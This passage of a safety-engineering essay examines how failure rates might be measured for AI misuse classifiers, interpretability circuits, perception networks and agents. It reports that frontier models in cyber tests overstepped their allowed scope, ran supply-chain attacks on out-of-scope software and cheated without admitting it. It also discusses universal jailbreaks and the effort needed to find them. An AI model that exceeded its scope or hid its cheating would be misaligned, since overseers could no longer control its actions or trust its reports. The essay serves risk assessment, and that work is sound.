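By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak of the prototype in 3,000 hours would imply, at 95% confidence, a rate below one per 1,000 hours, but only if each hour was a random draw from the hours that future attackers will put in. There are several reasons in the record to doubt that assumption.

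In the seven-day public demonstration, the four people who cleared all eight questions did so in the last two days. If successes came at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in those two days would be less than 1%. Effort may have been uneven, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but the likelier explanation is that participants learned from their failed attempts.

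The two-stage cascade is a better-matched case. In 569,000 attempts, no tester in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bound on the failure rate calculated from the programme would have been fairly accurate for its participants but poor for the outside experts.

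Even the exposure, meaning the hours of attack used to calculate the failure rate, is open to argument. The 3,700 hours of the public demonstration include only the 339 people who passed at least one question. Counting everyone gives 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours, which would cut the rate of universal jailbreaks by nearly two-thirds with no change to the classifier. Neither total is obviously wrong, since someone who gives up at the first question is still a kind of attacker, perhaps the most common kind.

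The tests may also exaggerate the danger. Participants in Anthropic's demonstration learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in live service it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness.

Outside tests, misses are very hard to detect. Unlike a blocked request, which leaves a record, a successful one looks like any other conversation unless someone reads it. Digital Trends, citing the Journal's report, says that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons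 With Claude* (Leong, 2026) covers five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. In one, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily.

Five known cases, or a few hundred, are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, and nobody knows how many others went undetected. The cases are also hard to classify because, as Anthropic stressed, vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens.

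Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate the chance of real harm from test results. They modeled a dangerous project as a chain of steps in which the attacker needs an answer at each step. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer each time, which was their best tester's success rate. Ignoring partial answers, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer the model as an illustration and concede that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a method that worked for one step may well work for the next.

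### Effort in place of a rate

People who attack a safeguard have limited time and patience, so a developer can measure how long the safeguard takes to defeat instead of how often it fails. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of choosing a denominator, because attackers have to put in those hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that four testers' methods defeated the old design after an average of 27 hours, each able to answer every question in half the detail of an unguarded model. Only one such method defeated the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

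These figures count only the hours of testers who succeeded. Others spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a serious vulnerability, and how much weight those hours deserve depends on whether the attacker of concern resembles the one successful tester or the rest. Other tests produced much shorter times. Digital Trends reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, but its account doesn't show which safeguards were active or how the answers would have scored under Anthropic's rules.

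Hours can't go into an AND gate, which takes probabilities. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, show what they can go into. Their model starts from attackers who lack expertise. In a year, a of them make a serious attempt, and each success does damage D. The density f(t) describes how much time t they are willing to invest, and p(t) is their chance of success after that time. The expected damage per year is

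risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change only p. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day and needs r of them to reach a given chance of success, which takes r/Q days. If getting those r requests past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance, and fewer people will persist that long. Testers estimate E(r) by timing themselves as they work through a list of harmful requests, and the developer adds time for obstacles such as replacing banned accounts.

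An example with invented numbers shows how the model uses the hours. Ten people a year make an attempt that takes 60 working days and 100 requests with an unguarded assistant, and those who finish have a 1% chance of success. If the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 90 days, 51% of them finish, which gives about 0.051 successes a year.

Adding a classifier that a universal jailbreak defeats after 30 hours of work, or about four working days, lowers the share of attackers who persist to 49% and the rate to 0.049 a year, which is hardly any protection. If the classifier instead forces the attacker to spend 10 hours on every request, the delay is 125 days, only 13% persist, and the rate drops to 0.013 a year. This is why Anthropic's bounties reward universal jailbreaks, which an attacker has to develop only once.

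The result is a frequency per year, which can start an event tree or be added to other causes of the same accident. But most of its inputs don't come from the classifier. Experts on the threat in question estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that time is the only thing the assistant changes. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them err on the safe side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, similarly says that testing can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

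Measurements in hours also go out of date. An hour with automated tools may achieve as much as many hours without them, and once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case with example settings and found that the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers still had to carry out the rest of the project. They propose that developers keep paying testers while the model is in service and commit to fixing a breach, or restricting access, within a month. They accept that a month would be too slow for a harm that an attacker could cause within days of getting the answers.

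## Circuits and features found by interpretability

A safeguard classifier has a clear boundary because it takes in text and outputs a score. It is much less clear that anything inside the main network has one, and Wisakanto and colleagues doubted it. Interpretability researchers have since collected a fair amount of evidence on the question, mostly from small models doing short grammar exercises.

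### How researchers find a circuit

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "this word is a person's name". Many features seem to correspond to directions in the network's activations, so a researcher can estimate how strongly a feature is present by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction. The probes used as safeguards rely on this. The components in a circuit usually compute some features and pass them to later components.

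A language model's components are mostly attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process each word separately. They are arranged in layers, and each component adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. GPT-2 small, the model circuit researchers study most, has 144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons.

The standard exercise is the indirect-object task, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, where a third name replaces the second "John" so that nothing favours Mary over John. They then rerun the clean prompt with one component's activations replaced by those from the corrupted run, which they call patching. If the model scores Mary 3 points above John on the clean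 prompt and 2 points above after patching, that component accounts for 1 point of the gap. Researchers repeat this for every component, average over many prompts and keep the components with the largest effects.

Recent work mostly patches the connections between components, called edges. Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, so testing 10,000 edges on 1,000 prompts takes 20 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation changes the output. The simplest version, edge attribution patching, takes three passes through the network per prompt.

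To check the result, researchers hold every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value and let only the circuit respond to the clean prompt. Let Q be the change in the Mary–John gap between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(full model).

If the full model's gap rises from 0 to 3 and the circuit's from 0 to 2.7, the faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the whole effect by itself.

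### One circuit, one demand, one failure

The number of possible parts depends on how finely a researcher describes the network. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, divide GPT-2 small into 156 components, 10,296 edges between components, or 658,944 pairs of an edge and a signal it can carry. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, count edges differently and get about 30,000 for the same model. Two prompts can use the same heads but different edges, or the same edges with different signals, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the prompts use one circuit or two.

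It's also hard to define a demand. In the laboratory, a demand is a prompt built from a template, such as "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to". In real use, people write about giving things in many different ways, often with pronouns or with the names paragraphs apart, and nobody has defined which of these prompts belong to the indirect-object task. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as all the prompts that use the same circuit. This would give developers something to test against, but they couldn't then use the task to identify the circuit.

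A wrong answer, such as "John" where the model should have written "Mary", is easy to recognize, but it is a failure of the whole model and can be counted without looking inside the network for a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full GPT-2 small got every prompt right on an indirect-object test drawn from the same source as the prompts used for circuit discovery, and 79% right on a harder version with prompts from a shifted distribution. Its probability of failure on demand was therefore close to 0 in the first operational profile and 0.21 in the second.

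Circuit researchers publish a number that resembles a failure rate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call it circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit running alone gives a different answer from the full model. They tried seven variants of the discovery method on the indirect-object task in a Llama model with a billion weights, and found circuits with 3 to 12 edges and circuit errors of 0.69 to 0.82. These numbers don't belong in a fault tree, because they measure how often the circuit disagrees with the model, and the model may have answered every prompt correctly.

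The data from Franco and colleagues have the opposite limitation, because they traced a circuit for each prompt but used only prompts that the model answered correctly. That makes sense for studying how the model does the task, but it leaves no failures to count.

### Circuits that change with the data

If a circuit is a real part, researchers should find roughly the same one each time they look. Méloux and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2. They used three tasks: the indirect-object task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. For each, they resampled the prompts 100 times, reran the whole search and compared the circuits.

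They measure similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1. The average under resampling was about 0.56, the score of two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges.

Part of this variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, and found that it varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The gradient estimates were noisier, and their standard deviation often exceeded the average. Because the search keeps only the edges that score above a cut-off, a small change in the scores can add or remove many edges.

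The choice of method mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants on the Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. The least similar circuit had an overlap of 0.086 on the task about years and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten edges, so a few different edges could produce a very low score, but this explanation is not very reassuring.

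Some of the noise can be removed. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to the best-known gradient method. This method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the output changes by the same amount in the first and last steps but not at all in the middle one. The activation really contributes 2/3, but the method multiplies the average gradient, 2/3, by the total change, 5/3, and gets about 1.1. It would therefore rank this activation above a component that really contributes 1.

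Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives the correct 2/3. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found in each. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, circuits found with CEAP overlapped across the sets at least as much as those found with the older method, and often more. Circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful.

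Faithfulness also varies sharply from one prompt to the next, even when researchers find a separate circuit for each. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1. When they allowed more edges, the faithfulness was off by about 80. They think this is largely harmless, because faithfulness is a ratio and its denominator, the full model's preference, is sometimes close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2.

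This complicates calling a circuit failed when its faithfulness is too far from 1, since many of the failures would be prompts on which the model barely had a preference. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives such prompts little weight. But errors in opposite directions then cancel, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots equally on the other half could look perfect, hiding errors that an engineer counting failures would want to know about.

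### Different wordings, different circuits

Rewording a prompt can change which circuit a model uses. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from many templates. The prompts fell into two large groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but barely at all between groups.

In one pair of prompts, the circuit found on the first prompt failed on the second. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", the start of a sentence like "The teachers the parent likes are strict". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 160, an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit favoured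 the wrong form by 0.22. The second prompt's circuit did much better on the first prompt, where it favoured the correct form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

Adjusting a circuit to control a model is risky because an adjustment that works on the test prompts could have the opposite effect on an untested wording. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since there is no limit to the number of prompt templates.

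They also tested a possible remedy, training models with most of their weights fixed at zero, hoping this would force them to reuse one circuit. The tests used small models that write Python, on the tasks of choosing the right closing quotation mark and telling "else" from "elif". For circuits containing about 5% of the edges, overlap between templates was 0.21 to 0.45, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. Cutting the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But ordinary dense models already reached 0.37 to 0.42, and overlap between the two unrelated tasks also rose in the sparse models, so those models may have been reusing the same few neurons for everything.

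| What changed | Average overlap | Edges shared by two 100-edge circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.56 | 72 |
| New dataset from the same generator (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.79 | 88 |
| Prompts paraphrased (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.80 | 89 |
| Different template, code models (Wu and colleagues) | 0.21–0.45 | 35–62 |

The third and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. Méloux and colleagues found circuits most stable under paraphrasing, while Wu and colleagues treat rewording as the hardest case and cite the 2025 version of Méloux's study as evidence. The findings may differ because Méloux's team averaged over a whole dataset before looking for a circuit, which would blend the circuits for different wordings into one that changes little. The first three rows are also not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement. It is odd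 that a new dataset gave more stable circuits than a resampled old one, since both should have similar sampling noise if they are the same size.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest reporting a circuit as stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 under at least 100 resamplings. Their own circuits averaged 0.56.

### Families of circuits

Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 indirect-object prompts one by one and found that their circuits were not all unrelated. If every prompt had its own unrelated circuit, there would be no parts whose failure rates could be measured. The prompts covered 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination. The models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights.

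ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt. It starts from the components that push the output towards the right name. For each attention head involved, it looks for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending to the word in question. It then repeats the search on the components that sent those signals until it reaches the early layers.

Each model had more than one indirect-object circuit, and the circuits formed families. In GPT-2 small, the families depended on whether the right answer came first or second in the opening pair of names. In Pythia, they depended on the wording. In Gemma, neither name order nor wording explained them well. Circuit size also varied, with Gemma's average ranging from about 140 edge-signal pairs for one wording to about 650 for another.

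In GPT-2 small, the researchers identified what differed between the families. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses that mark to find and copy her name. When the answer is the first name, this mark doesn't help, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The same late head copies the name in both cases, but the signals it receives point in partly opposite directions.

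Circuits in the same family are less alike than the word "family" suggests. Franco and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 small, circuits for prompts with the same name order were on average only 2% to 4% closer together than circuits for all prompts. Circuits for prompts with the same wording were 1% to 15% closer in GPT-2 small, 8% to 22% closer in Pythia and 1% to 6% closer in Gemma. These distances may understate the similarity, because they come from the finest description of the network, at which nearly any two circuits look different. The circuits looked much more alike at the level of whole heads. A circuit whose boundary is sharp only at one level of description is still much less clearly defined as a part than a pump is.

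### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Because circuit searches are unstable, Anani and colleagues keep only the components that the search finds consistently. They randomly delete examples from the discovery dataset, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. With their usual settings for image models, they delete each example with probability 0.6 and certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of runs, or as out if it is absent from more than 95%. They leave the remaining components undecided and exclude them from the circuit.

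A theorem turns these votes into a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, a certified component keeps its status if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of deletion. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. To cover five changes with the same τ, each run would have to delete about 89% of the examples, which works only if the dataset is large. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets.

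The certified circuits were also smaller than the ordinary ones. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, the certified circuit kept 13% of the edges and the ordinary one kept 30%, and both answered every prompt correctly. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits contained 34% of the units on average, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 95%, compared with 83%.

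On a set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. It seems unlikely that removing most of a network makes it thirteen times better at recognising things. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, which measures misses but not false alarms. A trimmed network that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles.

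The guarantee provides little of what a failure rate needs. It concerns whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a certified component can belong to a circuit that usually gives wrong answers. It covers changes to a few discovery examples, but a new group of users might change all of them. It also applies to only one search method at a time, and in the Llama experiments, changing the method altered the circuit far more than resampling did. The guarantee does partly meet the first condition for a failure rate, that the part be definable, because two people who use the same method on nearly the same data will agree about the certified components.

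### Self-repair

A fault tree needs to connect the failure of a part to the failure of the system. For circuits, researchers can test this connection by removing a part and seeing whether the model still works. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022, when they first described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They removed the heads that copy the right name to the output and expected the model to fail, but the gap between its scores for the two names shrank by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, had taken over the copying.

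Researchers now call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in several model families by removing individual heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, moving the output past where it had been. Part of the effect came from a step near the end of the network that rescales the running total. If one component's contribution disappears, the rescaling makes the others larger.

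A fault tree can handle redundancy, as the two cooling pumps showed. If a head failed on 1% of prompts and its backup failed on 10% of those, both would fail on 0.1%. But the backup's failure rate in those cases is hard to measure. Engineers know about a standby pump from the plant's plans, and they test it every month. Researchers find a backup head only after removing the main one, and how much it makes up for the loss depends on the prompt. An analyst who measured each head separately might conclude that none of them mattered and leave them all out of the tree.

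Stopping a pump in a test imitates something that happens in service, but removing a head does not, because heads don't drop out of a finished network in use. When the model gets an indirect-object sentence wrong, every head has worked as trained (chip faults aside), and their combination gave the wrong answer. Removing a head measures how much the output depends on it, which is closer to an importance measure (how much of the total risk depends on one part) than to a failure rate.

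### How much of a model the circuits cover

Even a stable circuit would be of limited use if researchers could find one for only a few behaviours. The best-known attempt at wide coverage is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced individual prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers built a stand-in for the model with interpretable features in place of its neurons, then drew attribution graphs, diagrams of how those features influenced one another on the way to the answer. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph showed a step for "Texas" before "Austin".

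"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. An engineer can't assume that the remaining prompts behave like these. The model may well handle easily traced prompts in a simpler way, so a failure rate calculated from them could be too low for the rest.

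Franco and colleagues measured coverage differently. They asked a language model to write a short description of each signal in their circuits, then checked whether a judge could use it to tell texts that strongly triggered the signal from random ones. The description worked better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma is by far the largest of the three, and current commercial models are much larger still. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that coverage may be lower in larger models.

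The test was also lenient. Among texts that the judge accepted as matching a description, the median share that strongly triggered the signal was between 58% and 68%, depending on the model. Like circuit error, these are errors in the description, not in the signal.

### What carries over from model to model

The best evidence that networks have real parts is that similar mechanisms recur across models. The clearest example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr", the head finds what followed the earlier "Mr" and raises the chance of "Dursley". Researchers at Anthropic reported such heads in 2022 in models ranging from very small ones to one with 13 billion weights. Induction heads are also part of the indirect-object circuit, where they help detect that a name has appeared twice.

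Franco and colleagues found further signs of common structure. In GPT-2 small, one head in the middle of the network received almost identical signals whichever name came first. They also weakened or strengthened signals in the known indirect-object circuit that pass from induction heads to the heads that suppress the repeated name, and from those to the heads that copy the answer. This changed performance on the task substantially, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. This is good evidence that the circuits describe something the models use.

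Generally, though, the same roles recur while the components that fill them can differ. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The kinds of heads involved appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size, and the overall procedure stayed much the same, but the heads carrying it out changed over time. Similarly, in the GPT-2 circuits, a head in the fifth layer did nearly the same thing for one name order as a head in the fourth layer did for the other.

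Reactor engineers could pool data on different makes of pump because they had failure records. No one has kept such records for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and a head's effect depends on the rest of the model. Someone who finds an induction head in a new model therefore can't look up how often it will fail. Earlier findings do suggest that a new model probably has such a head, which helps researchers know where to look.

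Circuits might still help a tester estimate a failure rate for the model's behaviour. The rule of three holds only for independent demands, and it is often unclear whether two prompts differ enough to count separately. Grouping prompts by the circuit the model uses is one way to decide. Suppose a model uses one circuit for 90% of requests of some kind and another for the remaining 10%, and fails on 0.1% of the first group and 5% of the second. The overall probability of failure on demand is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. If the two groups become equally common, it rises to about 2.6%, which the tester can calculate without a new test.

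The scheme helps only if prompts that share a circuit also share a failure rate. Franco and colleagues could test this by tracing the prompts that their models got wrong as well as the ones they got right. Testing a behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing a dangerous request, would be even more useful, because a fault tree would not include a wrong name at the end of a sentence.

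## The whole model as one part

A fault tree doesn't depend on why a part fails, so engineers can treat the whole network as a single part and count its wrong answers per demand without looking inside it. This works best for a narrow network that does one job in conditions described in advance.

### A person on the track

Suppose a supplier promises that its camera system detects a person on a railway track with a sensitivity of 99.9999%. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that this promise makes sense only relative to an expected environment. It means that the system misses at most one in a million of the people who appear on the track in that environment.

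The score depends on the mix of inputs, as it did for the booking program that crashed on apostrophes, but testers can correct for a wrong mix. In his example, a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% if 90% of the test pictures show cats. Its accuracy is 90.7% when weighted for Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs.

For railways, Wiesbrock proposes a catalogue of everything the camera may capture, such as kinds of track, signals, weather, people and vehicles, with a probability for each combination. Testers draw test cases in those proportions or re-weight existing results to match. They keep splitting the categories until the system is about equally likely to fail on every case within a category. He admits that nobody can do this thoroughly with realistic resources, but thinks a rough model is better than none.

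He also gives a formula for the number of test cases:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest miss rate the railway will accept and p is the rate the supplier expects. z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and set the risks of failing a good system and passing a bad one. If p₀ is one in a million, p is half that, and both risks are 5%, the test needs about 32 million encounters with a person on the track. Wiesbrock recommends generating them in simulation, but this helps only if the system responds to simulated people as it does to real ones.

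An average over the whole environment can also hide a bad result for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, the railway accepts one miss in 100 million. The system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the system meets the requirement on average, though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock would require the system to pass separately for each group.

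### From an aircraft's safety target to a single image

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a neural network's performance requirement from a safety target. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Aviation engineers, like those who follow IEC 61508, normally calculate failure probabilities only for hardware, but Pai includes the network's failure probability in the fault tree.

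The detector examines 12 images during the approach and reports a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of no warning is

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The chance equals the budget when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, at which the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that is wrong about one image in ten can thus be good enough.

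Checking the 0.1 rate requires η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent test images, where ε is the tolerated error in the measured rate and δ is the maximum allowed chance of a larger error. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, that is at least 26,393 images.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they show the same sign in nearly the same light. If glare always hid the sign in all 12 or in none, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate of 2 in 10,000. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says he uses the assumption only to set the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences. That is reasonable, but it brings back the need for a larger test. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the allowed rate takes about 15,000 independent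 approaches without a missed sign.

### Rates that depend on the weather

A camera that works well in sunshine may do badly in fog, so one rate for all conditions can mislead. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night", and keep a separate record for each. If a detector has found r people and missed s in some situation, its estimated chance of finding the next one is

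E = r/(r + s + 2) + a × 2/(r + s + 2),

where a is the engineer's guess before seeing any data, usually 0.5. The fraction 2/(r + s + 2) measures how much of the estimate still rests on that guess.

They tried this on an object detector and a public collection of pictures taken from cars. Across all conditions, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, which gives an estimate of 0.653. The estimate was 0.650 on clear days and 0.581 on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 people and missed 17, so the estimate is 5/24 + 0.5 × 2/24, or 0.25.

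The detector is very probably bad in fog, unless most of the 22 people appeared in one or two pictures. A 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a sign that engineers need more data, which seems to understate the problem.

To get an overall rate, an operator weights the rate for each situation by how often that situation occurs. If a fifth of encounters were in fog like this and the rest were on clear days, the detector would find about 57% of people instead of 65%. This method removes much of the instability, because a change in the weather changes the weights but not the rate for each situation.

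Herd and colleagues list the method's limitations. It counts old observations as much as new ones, so a detector that is getting worse is still rated partly on its better years. It also counts a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far away. With dozens of conditions, most combinations would have hardly any data, and the record doesn't include situations that nobody thought of.

### Agents on benchmarks

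Nobody has a list of the situations a general-purpose model will face, so researchers measure it on tasks they choose. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests, and the team used only the 26 tasks that other researchers had found free of errors. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, failing tools and rearranged data.

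They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and rewording | Most models coped with tool failures and changed formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
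| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how seriously | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly.

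Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of runs can therefore score differently. An agent that always fails the same fifth of the tasks and always completes the rest scores 1, while one that fails a fifth of its runs at every task has a true score of 0.6², or 0.36. Using only five runs per task inflates the score. The second agent would score about 0.49 on average, and an agent that succeeds half the time at every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

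Most of the twelve metrics compare or summarise performance and have no place in a fault tree. The exception is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule, which is a probability of failure on demand with a task as the demand. Rabanser and colleagues combine it with severity:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations.

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. This score is kept out of the overall average so that good behaviour elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But the score can still obscure how severe the violations were, because one serious violation counts the same as four minor ones. Another language model judges the violations, and it can be wrong.

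The rate also can't be very precise with only 26 tasks. Even if an agent never broke a rule on τ-bench, we could claim only that it breaks one in fewer than about 11% of such tasks. Running each task five times doesn't help much, for the reason given earlier about repeated requests.

### Harmful actions per run

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published rates for a more serious failure involving supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave three OpenAI models a simulated security test and recorded how often they completed such an attack on software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in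 none.

The 29.2% is a rate per run, meaning one complete attempt at the exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. It is not a rate per user request or per hour of ordinary service, so multiplying it by the number of people who use the model would be meaningless.

Both percentages fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, though they would also fit a multiple of 48. If there were 48 runs per model, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, which would then support only a rate below about 6%.

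AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may act differently than it would outside one. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the 29.2% figure is partly a result of not having one.

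Agreeing on the number of failures can be as hard as choosing the denominator. After agents exceeded the permitted scope in one of its own cyber tests, AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 such cases. They came from 10 runs, so 8% of runs had at least one case, and there were 16 cases per 100 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 17 cases in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 2 cases in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

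A model's own account is a poor way to detect such failures. AISI measured cheating in cyber tests, such as taking a prohibited shortcut to the answer, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. Testers have to check what an agent did, and any cheating they miss counts as a success.

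### Failures too rare to see

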